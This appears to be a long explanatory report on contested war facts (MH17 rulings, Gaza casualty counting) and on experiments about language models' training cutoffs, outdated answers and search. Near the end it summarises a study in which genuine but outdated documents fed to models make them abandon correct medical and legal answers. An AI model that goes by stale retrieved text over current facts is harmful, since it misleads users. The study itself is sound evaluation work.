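MH17 was flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur on 17 July 2014 when it broke up over the part of eastern Ukraine where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the government, killing all 298 people on board. Shortly afterwards, a social media page associated with the separatist commander Igor Girkin said that fighters had brought down a Ukrainian military transport plane. The post disappeared once it was clear the aircraft was an airliner. Within days, Russia's Defence Ministry suggested that a Ukrainian fighter jet had been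 nearby, and Russian officials later argued that Ukraine had fired a surface-to-air missile.

Over the next eleven years, five bodies reached conclusions about the case, each with the power to answer a different question.

| Body | What it could decide | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch Safety Board, October 2015 | The cause of the crash, but not blame | A Buk surface-to-air missile destroyed the aircraft |
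| Joint Investigation Team, 2016 and 2018 | Where the missile came from and whom to suspect, but not guilt | Separatist-held farmland; a launcher from a Russian army brigade |
| District Court of The Hague, November 2022 | Whether four individuals were guilty | Three guilty of murder, one acquitted |
| Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), May and June 2025 | Whether Russia had broken aviation law | It had |
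| European Court of Human Rights, July 2025 | Whether Russia had violated human rights | It had |

The Safety Board investigates accidents to help prevent others, and Dutch law does not allow it to address liability. Its investigators found steel fragments from a warhead in the bodies of the cockpit crew, including some with a distinctive bow-tie shape that pointed to one type of Buk warhead. They used the damage to calculate a launch area of about 320 square kilometres. They did not say who controlled that area, but they faulted Ukraine for leaving its airspace open.

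The Joint Investigation Team consisted of police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine. It used intercepted phone calls, witnesses, and photographs of the launcher on the road to narrow the launch area from 320 square kilometres to a single field. It announced the launch site in 2016 and, in 2018, traced the launcher to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade. In 2023 it reported "strong indications" that President Putin had approved the supply of the weapon, but said it did not have enough evidence to prosecute anyone else and suspended its work. "Strong indications" means something short of proof, so a report that Putin was "found responsible" for the missile would be wrong.

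The judges in The Hague needed evidence against named people. They convicted two Russians, Girkin and Sergey Dubinskiy, and a Ukrainian, Leonid Kharchenko, in their absence and sentenced them to life. They acquitted Oleg Pulatov, the only defendant to send lawyers, because they could not establish that he had contributed to the use of the missile. Nobody identified the crew members who fired it, so the verdict covers the men who obtained and deployed the launcher. Moscow called the verdict "scandalous" and refused to extradite anyone, according to The Moscow Times (2025).

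None of this bound Russia as a state. Australia and the Netherlands had taken their claims to the ICAO Council in March 2022 under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Article 3 *bis* requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that the claims were "well founded in fact and in law", according to ICAO. Associated Press' *Russia's appeal on MH17 ruling to UN court* notes that the Council had never before resolved a dispute between states. The UK Government's *MH17* mentions a "clear majority" in favour. The Council is made up of governments, not judges, so it is fair to treat its vote differently from a court's verdict.

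The Council had not yet given its reasons on 12 May. It adopted its formal decision on 30 June, which the American Society of International Law (ASIL) gives as the date of the finding. A reader who sees both dates could easily think there were two rulings.

Russia withdrew from the proceedings in 2024 (RBC-Ukraine, *Russia appeals UN court ruling over MH17*), but it appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025, insisting that the appeal did not mean it recognised the decision. It argues that the Chicago Convention "does not apply to situations of armed conflict" (The Moscow Times). It also contests jurisdiction, procedure and the facts (Associated Press, *Russia appeals global aviation agency’s decision blaming it for downing MH17*, 2025). It calls the Netherlands an "interested party" and accuses Ukraine of supplying "fabricated evidence" (Meduza, *Russia appeals U.N. aviation authority ruling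 holding it responsible for 2014 downing*, 2025). Australia's foreign minister promised to resist the appeal strongly (Australian Aviation, *Canberra slams Russia’s ‘deplorable’ MH17 appeal*).

Ukraine was both a party to the war and a member of the investigation team, so the objection to its role deserves a response. The Hague judges addressed it when they considered and rejected the claim that Ukraine had manipulated the phone intercepts. The argument about armed conflict is a question of law that evidence from the wreckage cannot settle. Under Article 86 of the Convention, an appeal suspends a Council decision of this kind until the ICJ has ruled, so a careful answer that mentions the ICAO finding also has to mention the appeal.

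The judgment of the European Court of Human Rights is firmer. Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, but the Court can still judge what Russia did before then. On 9 July 2025 its Grand Chamber held Russia responsible for the deaths on MH17. It also found that Russia's refusal to cooperate and its false accounts had worsened the relatives' suffering. The judges did not need to decide whether a Russian soldier or a separatist had fired the missile, because they held Russia responsible for the actions of both. Nobody can appeal against a Grand Chamber judgment, but the Kremlin said it considered the ruling null and void.

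In its January 2024 judgment on terrorism financing, the ICJ rejected Ukraine's argument that supplying the launcher was a way of financing terrorism. The judges held that the treaty covers money and other financial assets but not weapons, so they did not decide who shot down MH17. The Nightly's headline, *International Court of Justice throws out Ukraine’s MH17 and reparations claims*, is accurate, but a model that finds it and the European judgment may wrongly report that international courts disagree about MH17.

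Court rulings can also make older summaries outdated. International Intrigue's *The International Court of Justice considers Ukraine and Russia* mentions that the Netherlands and Ukraine had sued Russia at the European Court, which was up to date until the Court ruled. A model with a training cutoff of June 2025 would still describe the case as pending.

### How Gaza's Health Ministry counts

Nobody has a complete list of who was in Gaza or who has died there, so the death toll depends on how the people counting deaths learn of them.

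At first nearly all the Health Ministry's figures came from hospital morgues, where staff recorded each body's name, age, sex and identity number. As hospitals in the north stopped working in late 2023, the ministry began adding deaths reported in the media. In early 2024 it opened an online form for families to report relatives whose bodies had never reached a morgue, and a committee reviewed each report before confirming it. A jump in the total can therefore reflect a day of heavy fighting or newly approved reports of deaths from months before.

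Before 8 May 2024, the United Nations humanitarian office, OCHA, had been publishing figures from Gaza's government media office, which counted more than 14,500 children and 9,500 women among about 34,700 dead. OCHA then switched to the Health Ministry's breakdown, which covered only people the ministry had fully identified. At the end of April there were 24,686 of them, including 7,797 children and 4,959 women. Nearly 10,000 other bodies had no complete record and were left out of the breakdown, but many people thought the United Nations had halved its count of women and children killed.

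The UN's total death toll for Gaza had not fallen, despite headlines suggesting it had. But critics had a point about the share of women and children, which was about 69 per cent of the dead under the old figures and about 52 per cent of the identified dead under the new ones. Unless the unidentified dead were overwhelmingly women and children, the earlier share was too high. A summary such as "the UN revised Gaza's death toll" doesn't convey that the new figures corrected this share and left the total unchanged.

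Israeli officials raised broader objections, pointing out that Hamas runs the ministry and that the ministry does not separate fighters from civilians. They also accused it of including natural deaths and people killed by misfired Palestinian rockets. The point about fighters is correct, and it limits what anyone can conclude from the total. The lists also contained errors. Sky News reported in April 2025 that the ministry had removed more than 1,800 names, nearly all from the online form, after some families' claims failed its checks or needed further review. Those names are a small part of the total, and the errors do not show that the total is too high, because the lists may also be missing people.

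### Estimating the deaths that nobody recorded

Capture-recapture analyzes lists of the dead with the same reasoning biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The biologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch some more. The share of marked fish in the second catch approximates the share of all the fish in the lake that they marked.

Suppose a hospital has a list of 600 people killed in a city, relatives have compiled another list of 400, and 240 names appear on both. The hospital recorded 240 of the relatives' 400, or 60 per cent. If it recorded the same share of all the dead, then its 600 names are 60 per cent of the total:

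600 × 400 / 240 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 600 + 400 − 240 = 760 different people. The other 240 are on neither list. (That this equals the overlap is a coincidence of these numbers.)

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one does not make a person more or less likely to be on the other. This assumption is doubtful in a war, and the resulting estimate can be too high or too low.

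Suppose that 1,000 people died, but that deaths in accessible districts tend to appear on both lists while deaths in besieged ones appear on neither. The overlap grows to, say, 300, and the estimate falls to 600 × 400 / 300 = 800, which is too low. If relatives instead mainly report people who never reached a hospital, the overlap shrinks to 160 and the estimate rises to 1,500, which is too high. This second error could happen in practice, because the ministry's online form was meant for such deaths.

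Matching names across lists is another problem. If 40 of the 240 shared names are missed because of different spellings, the overlap is counted as 200 and the estimate rises to 1,200. Airwars' page on al-Ahli spells one bereaved family's name Totah, Toteh and Toutah. Identity numbers help, but posts by grieving relatives rarely include them.

Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues applied the method to Gaza in *The Lancet* in January 2025. They used the ministry's hospital records, its online form and obituaries on social media. With three lists, researchers can measure whether any two overlap more or less than expected and adjust for it, although they must still assume that no dependence involves all three at once. A family that died together, with nobody left to fill in a form or write an obituary, would be missing from two lists and perhaps all three.

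"Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip from Oct 7, 2023, to June 30, 2024", a paper in *The Lancet*, estimated that 64,260 people died of traumatic injuries in that period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The Gaza Health Ministry's count for the same period was 37,877, about 59 per cent of the estimate. The real uncertainty is wider than the interval, which accounts for chance but not for a mistaken assumption about the lists of deaths used in the analysis.

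A household survey can check a death toll because it does not depend on lists of the dead. Around the start of 2025, interviewers working for Michael Spagat and colleagues visited 2,000 households in Gaza and asked who had lived there before the war and what had happened to them. In a preprint in June 2025, Spagat and colleagues estimated 75,200 violent deaths up to 5 January, with an interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry had counted about 45,800 by then, or 61 per cent of the estimate. The interviewers could not work in Rafah or parts of the north, so they relied on people displaced from those areas. The survey also missed households in which everyone had died, which would make the estimate too low.

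Any errors in the two studies would have different causes, yet the studies arrived at nearly the same ratio. This agreement is good evidence that the ministry missed a large share of deaths during the first fifteen months. It does not justify dividing today's total by 0.6, because the ministry has since added many of the people it had missed.

In late January 2026 Israeli newspapers, including *Haaretz*, reported that the military now accepted that about 70,000 Palestinians had died in the war, close to the ministry's figure. The military's spokesperson responded that the published details did not reflect official data. A writer can therefore accurately say that Israeli officials privately accepted the approximate total, but not that Israel formally endorsed the ministry's count. The reports also did not establish how many of the dead were fighters.

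The ministry's total passed 70,000 on 29 November 2025, seven weeks into a ceasefire, and was above 71,600 at the end of January 2026. It kept rising as rescuers dug out bodies, the committee approved older cases and further attacks killed more people. Even a figure copied correctly from the ministry therefore needs a date.

### Intent, lawfulness and access to the site

Fragments can identify a munition, and damage can show the direction it came from. If investigators also know the weapon's range, they can map the area it must have been fired from. They often need other evidence to narrow that area further. For MH17, investigators needed phone calls and photographs to narrow a large area to a particular launcher.

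The crew's intent was even harder to establish, because the fragments would have looked the same whether or not the crew knew the aircraft was an airliner. Both the Hague court and the European Court thought the crew had probably mistaken it for a military aircraft. In The Hague, this mistake did not save the defendants, because separatist fighters had no legal right to shoot down any aircraft. A soldier with that right who made the same mistake might have had a defence, so the outcome depended on a question of legal status that missile experts could not have answered.

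Even proof that a misfired rocket caused the al-Ahli explosion would not settle whether anyone broke the law. Nobody would have aimed the rocket at the hospital, but Human Rights Watch considers the rockets that Palestinian groups fire at populated areas unlawful because the groups cannot aim them accurately enough to avoid civilians. If the munition was Israeli, a court would need to know what the crew was aiming at and what it knew about the people in the courtyard.

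Death tolls also cannot settle whether an attack was lawful. A total of 70,000 rules out some accounts of the war, but lawyers judge an attack by what its commander knew and expected at the time. Breaking the toll down by age and sex does not separate civilians from fighters either. Most children and elderly people are civilians, but so are many men of fighting age.

Investigators can establish much more when they have access to the site and the weapon remnants. Human Rights Watch had both when it attributed the deaths of seven civilians in Jabalya, in northern Gaza, in May 2021 to a misfired rocket. It had neither at al-Ahli, and both sides have contributed to the lack of access. Gaza's authorities apparently removed the fragments, and Israel has kept out the UN Commission of Inquiry, which reported in United Nations (2024) that six requests for access had gone unanswered.

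## Experiments on what models know about their own cutoff

A model can describe the 2025 rulings on MH17 from stored knowledge only if its training data include them, and a developer's stated cutoff doesn't reliably indicate whether they do. Researchers have therefore tried to measure what models have learned and up to what date. Some tests have also found that models often don't use the newest facts they have learned.

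### Where a model's knowledge ends

A model's effective cutoff can differ from one source to another. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, tested this with monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity, or how badly it predicts a text, on every version. Perplexity is lowest for text that resembles what the model saw in training, so they took the month with the lowest average perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

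Three early open models, GPT-J, GPT-Neo and Pythia, best matched the versions of Wikipedia articles from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in their training data. RedPajamas matched versions from 2019, although its data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. FalconRW's developers excluded wikipedia.org from its data, but it still matched versions from around January 2020 because other websites had copied the articles.

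These models are now obsolete, but the web still has many old copies of Wikipedia articles that editors have since rewritten, including articles about wars.

Newer models have uneven knowledge too. Pęzik and colleagues tested 35 models on dated news questions, and the scores of 22 fell sharply at two or more dates. They suggest that these dates may correspond to separate phases of training. That doesn't explain well why 13 models from nine developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had a drop in February 2023, because so many companies are unlikely to have finished a phase in the same month. The developers may have relied on the same web archives, or the questions about later events may be harder.

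### The date a model gives for itself

Asking a model for its cutoff is quick but unreliable. Pęzik and colleagues compared each model's answer with the cutoff date its developer stated and with the dates at which the model's scores dropped.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Cutoff the model gave | Dates of drops in its scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
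| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | June 2024 | September 2021 or 2023 | June 2024 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | August 2024 | January 2023, March 2024 |

Most of a model's training text was written before the model existed, so it contains little about the model's cutoff. The developer probably has to add the date in later training. If so, a model whose answer matches the developer's may only be repeating the official date. Llama 4 Scout gave the same date as Meta, although its scores had fallen five months before that date.

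Published cutoff dates are hard to compare because they can mean different things. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish a cutoff to tell users when answers may become unreliable. Others use "cutoff" for the date of the newest material in the training data, which may be later. Pęzik and colleagues found that AI21 had given two dates for its Jamba Large 1.7 model, March and August 2024, but the model's scores had already dropped in February. Someone asking about a war needs to know when answers become unreliable more than the date of the newest training material, since a few documents from the final months may not include an important correction.

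A model's denial that it knows something is weak evidence that it doesn't, as GPT-4o's change of answer about the meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi suggests. Paleka and colleagues advise researchers to allow a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff date. For a model whose weights don't change after release, the release date is the only firm limit on its training data.

In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) told models to act as if their training had ended earlier than it had. They chose 900 historical events that Llama 3.3 could date correctly, including wars and battles, and asked it whether each had ever occurred. If the pretended cutoff was in or before the year of the event, the right answer was "no". Llama gave that answer 72 per cent of the time with a plain instruction, and 90 per cent of the time when it first had to restate its cutoff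 and recall relevant dated facts.

Models had more trouble ignoring an event when the question concerned only its consequences. On such questions, GPT-4o chose the right answer 51 per cent of the time with the plain instruction, but only 25 per cent when told to think step by step. Asai and colleagues suspect that the extra steps brought back the later facts the model was supposed to ignore. A cutoff date in a system prompt therefore does not reliably limit what models draw on.

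Models also differ in how often they decline to answer. After the last drop in its scores, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99 per cent of the news questions that Pęzik and colleagues asked, while its small Gemma 3 4B declined only 13 per cent. A larger Gemma 3 model declined 46 per cent, so small models may be more prone to inventing recent events.

### The year a model names and the year its grammar implies

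Many chatbots receive the current date in the system prompt, which should help them identify the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar et al., 2026) compares two ways to determine what year a model treats as the present.

One way to estimate a model's training cutoff is to look at the verb tenses it predicts. An experiment gave models sentence openings such as "In 1960 there", with different years, and recorded the probabilities of the next word. After "In 1960 there", the most likely word should be "was" or "were". If the year is in the future, it should be "is", "are" or "will". The first year for which the past tense is less likely than the other tenses is taken as the model's present year. In 13 models without instruction training, this year was on average 10 months away from the training cutoff. The perplexity method of Cheng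 and colleagues was off by 2.7 years on the same models.

The other method is to ask the model for its cutoff. Before instruction training, two versions of the open model OLMo2 gave erratic answers, averaging between 2011 and 2016, although their data ran to 2023. After instruction training, both gave 2023 every time.

Van Adrichem and colleagues found that stating a different year in the prompt changed the year that models named in 94.6 per cent of cases, across 351 target years, but changed the year implied by their verbs in only 1.7 per cent. After further training on text with shifted years, the year implied by the verbs matched the target year in one model out of eight.

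A model can thus repeat today's date correctly while its grammar still reflects an earlier year. But verb tense is only indirect evidence about facts, and the 13 models were small. The experiment does not show whether a model told the date will still name last year's prime minister.

### Why confidence does not reveal an outdated answer

*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models are less sure of answers that have gone out of date, using facts that change on a known day. It calls a fact "drifted" if the correct answer at the model's effective cutoff differs from the correct answer now. For example, Josh Shapiro succeeded Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in January 2023, so the governor's identity has drifted for Llama 2, which has a cutoff of September 2022, but not for Llama 3.1, which has a cutoff of December 2023.

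The test had 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts from Wikidata, a public database. Each question was about who headed a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year between 2010 and 2026. The researchers treated 27 April 2026, the date of their copy of the database, as the present. They tested six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

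Elbadry and colleagues trained a linear probe for each model. As a model begins its answer, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The probe multiplies the numbers from one layer by fixed weights and adds up the results. A higher total means the fact is more likely to have drifted. Elbadry and colleagues set the weights using facts whose status they knew, then tested the probe on different facts.

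They scored it by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen drifted case than to a randomly chosen undrifted one. If two drifted cases score 9 and 4, and two undrifted cases score 6 and 2, the drifted case scores higher in three of the four pairs of one drifted and one undrifted case, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

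A probe could score well using only the year in the question, because an answer for 2025 is more likely to have changed since the cutoff than one for 2012. To prevent this, the researchers used only questions about years after each model's cutoff, which lowered the scores by about 0.07 on average, to between 0.83 and 0.95.

Detectors based on confidence did little better than guessing. They used measures such as the probability the model assigned to its answer, or how much its answers varied over ten attempts, and averaged between 0.49 and 0.54. Three methods from earlier research that looked for signs of falsehood or uncertainty in a model's internal numbers averaged 0.53 to 0.57, though one reached 0.75 on the smallest model.

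Answers that named a former office-holder were especially hard to detect. The models were less certain on average when they invented a name than when they recalled a real one from the past. A filter set to flag answers above the 80th percentile of uncertainty missed 55 per cent of the recalled names. The models gave 31 per cent of those names with more confidence than their median correct answer. These figures cover only people who had left the post before the cutoff, and for one model they are based on 18 answers. Asking again doesn't help, because the model tends to give the same old name each time.

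Low confidence is therefore an unreliable sign that an answer is outdated. A chatbot that searches only when its confidence is low will often fail to search when its information is old.

The probe's success is harder to interpret. No model can have learned that a coach lost his job after its training ended, so the probe must respond to something indirect. Elbadry and colleagues think it responds to competition between the names of possible office-holders. They also asked pairs of models the same questions, with one model's cutoff before a change and the other's after it. The model with the earlier cutoff almost always got the higher drift score, which is good evidence that the signal depends on more than the question. But the year in a question could fall after one model's cutoff and before the other's, and the probe might partly be responding to that.

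The models seem to make little use of the signal. When the researchers removed a related pattern from Llama 2's calculations, none of 300 answers changed.

A similar probe probably would not work for claims about responsibility for an attack. A prime minister's years in office are a clue that she may have left by now, but nothing in the first reports from Velmora hinted that weapons specialists would blame the government seven months later. Elbadry and colleagues accept that contested facts would need a new kind of test, and that their results may not hold for the largest models. The six models they tested had little knowledge of these subjects. Between 46 and 76 per cent of each model's answers were errors about facts that had not drifted.

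### A reform that changed every address in Vietnam

Sometimes a model has learned an update and still gives the old answer. Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested this in *ViAdminShift* with a reform that took effect in Vietnam on 1 July 2025. The government reduced 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 local units ("wards" in the paper) with 3,321. Bình Dương province, for example, became part of Ho Chi Minh City. The reform has an exact date, and official tables match every old unit to its successors, so the right answers are not in dispute.

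Places whose province name stayed the same served as controls. A model could do well on the changed places just by naming a neighbouring province whenever a question hints at a merger, but it would then get the controls wrong.

In their main questions, Phan and Nguyen asked models which province an old ward belongs to. Each question had a plain version, one that began "as of" a month after the reform, and one that began "after the 2025 reorganisation". They counted a model as knowing about the reform if it gave only the new province for at least half of the changed wards when the question mentioned the reorganisation. Of 67 models, 20 passed. Two others would probably have passed, but too many of their answers came back empty, so 20 is a minimum.

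Fourteen of the 20 models named only the new province in at most 11 per cent of their answers to the plain questions. Meta's Muse-Glimmer, which receives today's date through its default settings, scored highest at 55 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 scored 52 and 51 per cent. Six models reached 100 per cent when the question included a date, so they had learned the new map but were answering the plain questions from the old one. Phan and Nguyen did not examine the training data, but they suggest that the old map may dominate because so much more has been written about it.

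Counting an answer as correct only if it names the new province alone makes some models look worse than they are. Claude Fable 5.1 named only the new province in 2 per cent of its answers but mentioned it in 86 per cent, usually after the old one. A reader would learn of the change from such an answer, but a program that extracts the first province named would record the old one.

Some of the old answers may have come from the wording of the question, because an address that names an abolished district could be taken as a question about the old map. Phan and Nguyen therefore asked about ward names that exist on both maps, without mentioning a district. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82 per cent of them. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 mostly put the new province first, so the original wording had affected their answers. A user who asks about a war in the vocabulary of its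 first weeks may likewise get an answer that was current then.

A model could know about a reform without knowing its details. OpenAI's GPT-6 named the right successor for all 29 provinces that had been merged into others. It named the right new ward only 40 per cent of the time, even when the question mentioned the reform, and several weaker models were right at most 4 per cent of the time. Similarly, a model may have learned that the ICJ ruled in a case without learning what it decided.

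The controls showed that hinting at a change can lead models to report changes that did not happen. When the question included a date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models that had passed a test of their knowledge of the reform, wrongly placed some unchanged wards in neighbouring provinces, and their accuracy on those wards fell by 18 to 21 percentage points. MiniMax-M3 had failed the knowledge test, but its score on changed wards rose from 0 to 43 per cent when the question mentioned the reorganisation, probably because it guessed. A model warned that its information about a war is out of date could make the same mistake and report a ruling that no court has made.

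### A date in the question or in the system prompt

After seeing their first results, Phan and Nguyen compared different places to put the date, so this part of their work is exploratory. They used 80 questions that left out the old province's name, so a model could not copy it. With no date, 78 to 100 per cent of each model's answers gave only the old province. In the table below, "Reasoning" means that the model worked through intermediate steps before answering.

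| Where the date appears | Answers giving only the old province, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| "Today is" in the system prompt | 68–100% for ten of 12 models; 31% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 19% for Sonnet 5.5 | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi-K3; 29–49% for GPT-6-Luna and Muse-Glimmer; at most 10% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 |
| "As of" in the question | 10–86% for seven of eight models; 1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% for seven of eight models; 31% for Muse-Glimmer |

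The date worked better in the question than in the system prompt, especially with reasoning. For GPT-6 without reasoning, the share of old answers was 74 percentage points lower with an "as of" date in the question than with today's date in the system prompt. Phan and Nguyen suggest that the model takes a date in the system prompt as the time of the conversation, and a date in the question as the period the answer should describe. That would fit van Adrichem and colleagues' finding that a model can take in the current year without adjusting everything else to it.

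Both the position and the wording of the date mattered. Moving the "today is" sentence from the system prompt into the question helped six of eight models. Keeping the date in the system prompt but rewording it as an "as of" instruction helped only three. Adding "currently" to the question worked about as well as a date for three Claude models.

Reasoning alone did not solve the problem. On plain questions that named the old province, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave only the new province in 51 per cent of answers without reasoning but in just 9 per cent with it, largely because with reasoning it tended to name both, with the old one first. Reasoning seems to help a model apply a date given in the question more than it leads the model to check whether the answer has changed.

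Giving models a tool to look up the date helped little. Without reasoning, five of six models never called it unprompted. Even when Phan and Nguyen supplied the tool's result, or mentioned the date earlier in the conversation, 69 to 99 per cent of answers gave only the old province. Having DeepSeek rewrite each question first made outdated answers less common. But DeepSeek also inserted the old province into 7 of the 80 questions as though it were still correct, and the rewriting lowered scores on unchanged places by 8 to 12 points.

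Most of these figures come from single runs. When the researchers repeated some tests, overall rates varied by up to 10 points, and adding a generic instruction to be a helpful assistant changed some results by as much as 45 points. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the 74-point difference for GPT-6 is still convincing, partly because a similar one appeared in a larger set of 300 questions.

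### Old and new documents side by side

A model that doesn't know about a change can still answer correctly if it reads an up-to-date document. Phan and Nguyen gave passages about the reform to 12 models, including seven small ones that had not learned of it. When given only a passage from after the reform, these seven answered 71 to 98 per cent of 1,262 questions correctly.

When the models had an old and a new passage from the same kind of source, 14 to 30 per cent of their answers were outdated. Labelling each passage with its date reduced that share by at most 4 percentage points. When the new passage was a Wikipedia excerpt and the old one was a short text that the researchers had generated from official tables, 32 to 62 per cent of the answers were outdated, perhaps because the generated text stated the old answer more plainly.

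The five models that knew about the reform gave outdated answers to at most 5 per cent of questions when the passages came from the same kind of source, and to 1 to 16 per cent in the harder test. These models were also larger or came from other companies, so the comparison can't show that knowing about the reform prevented outdated answers. If it did, search would be least reliable for models that don't already know about a change, which are the models that need search most.

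### From provinces to contested claims

On any given date, a ward in Vietnam belongs to one province and a football club usually has one head coach, so a test can use these facts in an answer key. An answer key for who caused the explosion at al-Ahli hospital is harder to write, because investigators reached different conclusions with different degrees of confidence, and none of their findings had the authority of an official list of wards. A fair test would have to check whether a model's answer said who reached each conclusion, when, and how confidently.

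None of these experiments tests models on a contested claim about a war, or a court ruling on one. Asai and colleagues came closest by asking about events that included wars and battles, but a model only had to say whether the event had occurred.

Any such test would also need a dated answer key. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared the official answers to time-sensitive questions in five widely used tests of factual accuracy with current sources in July 2025. Between 24 and 64 per cent of those answers appeared to be out of date, although the automatic search used to check them was only about 90 per cent accurate. One test from 2023 still listed China as the world's most populous country, so a model that correctly answered India would have been marked wrong. Even in *ViAdminShift*, four of the 7,995 answers are now correct only for July 2025, because Vietnam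 has since reclassified some units.

Court rulings would be easier to test than claims about who fired, because each has a date and an official text. One question could be whether the ICJ has ever held a state responsible for committing genocide, since the answer changed on 19 November 2026. A control question could be whether it has ruled on the merits of South Africa's case against Israel, since that answer has not changed. A model that answered yes to both would be making the same mistake as GLM-5.3 when it moved wards that had stayed where they were.

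## Experiments on whether search corrects outdated answers

Searching the web helps a chatbot a great deal with questions whose answers have changed since its training cutoff, if it finds the right page. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gave six open models an up-to-date document on each of 87 medical questions whose accepted answers had changed. The models then corrected at least 97 per cent of the answers they had got wrong without it. But a real search usually returns old pages too, and models handle those much less well.

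### Four steps at which search can fail

Suppose someone asks a chatbot in 2026 who hit the station in Velmora, the invented town where newspapers first blamed the rebels and weapons specialists later blamed the government. The search can go wrong in four places:

1. The model sees no reason to think the answer has changed, so it doesn't search.
2. It searches, but its query contains the old answer. "Velmora rebel rocket" mostly brings up reports that blame the rebels.
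3. The query is fine, but the search engine puts hundreds of early reports ahead of the dozen that corrected them.
4. The model reads the specialists' study alongside the early reports, and believes the early reports.

Experiments on search provide little evidence about the first step, whether a model decides to search, because researchers usually give the model documents or set it up to search. Models probably often fail to search, though. Most models in Phan and Nguyen's tests never looked up the date unprompted when they answered without reasoning, and ChatGPT relied on stored knowledge when it denied that Maduro had been captured.

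### An outdated page against a correct answer

Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 questions whose accepted answers had changed, in medicine, law, software and online platform rules. One example is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, a forty-year-old precedent that required judges to defer to federal agencies.

They first asked each question without any document. If the model answered correctly, they asked again with a short statement of the old answer, taken from a dated official source. They called an answer "poisoned" if the model no longer gave the current answer. The documents were all genuine and unaltered, and had once been correct.

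| Field | Correct answers lost, four open models | Correct answers lost, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66–91% | 89% (74 of 83) |
| Law | 20–62% | 26% (12 of 46) |
| Platform rules | 41–54% | 13% (2 of 15) |
| Software | 17–35% | 11% (2 of 18) |

The open models ranged from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones were not consistently safer. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92 per cent of the questions correctly in every field before it saw a document, but knowing the answers gave it little protection in medicine.

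These figures overstate the danger in one respect, because the prompt told the open models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge. GPT-5.5 seems to have had the same instruction. Another version of the prompt left out that instruction and described the document only as "retrieved documentation" from a given year. Llama-3.1-8B still lost 30 per cent of its correct medical answers and Qwen2.5-7B lost 37 per cent. In law they lost 17 and 44 per cent. Ahmed and colleagues report this neutral version only for these two small models, so it is unclear how often a leading model would abandon a correct answer without the instruction. But an operator who tells a chatbot to base its answers on search results is giving it much the same instruction.

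Recognising that a document was outdated did not prevent the error either. When asked to judge the documents, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When it had to follow the documents to answer questions, it still got 35 of 53 questions wrong.

### Which step fails most often

In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 144 questions about fast-changing facts, with and without search. Search raised every model's score. GPT-5.4 went from 48.6 to 70.1 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 34.0 to 64.6, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 26.4 to 49.3. Google's smaller Gemma-4-31B gained only two points. Scores would probably be higher on everyday questions, because the writers of 64 of the test questions had revised each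 one until leading models kept failing it.

The gain also depended on the search tool. GPT-5.4 reached 70.1 per cent with OpenAI's own search but only 36.1 per cent with DuckDuckGo, lower than its score without search. Poor search results probably displaced correct stored answers, as in the poisoning experiment, though Hu and colleagues did not test this directly.

The researchers checked whether each failed search by the two best models had found the necessary evidence. If it hadn't, an AI judge decided whether the query or the results were at fault. If it had, the researchers asked the question again and gave the model only the correct pages. A model that still failed had misread the evidence. If it succeeded, they added the other pages from the original search, and if it then failed, those pages had distracted it.

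In 88.9 per cent of the GPT-5.4 failures that Hu and colleagues reviewed, the model went wrong after it had found the evidence or been given it. The query or the search results were at fault in 27.8 per cent. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 100 and 23.1 per cent. A single failure could count towards both categories. Most of the trouble came at the last of the four steps, dealing with conflicting pages. The published statistics imply only 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference between the two categories is large enough to be convincing. Hu and colleagues had excluded cases in which the answer key was wrong, and three-quarters of those keys were wrong because the answer had changed.

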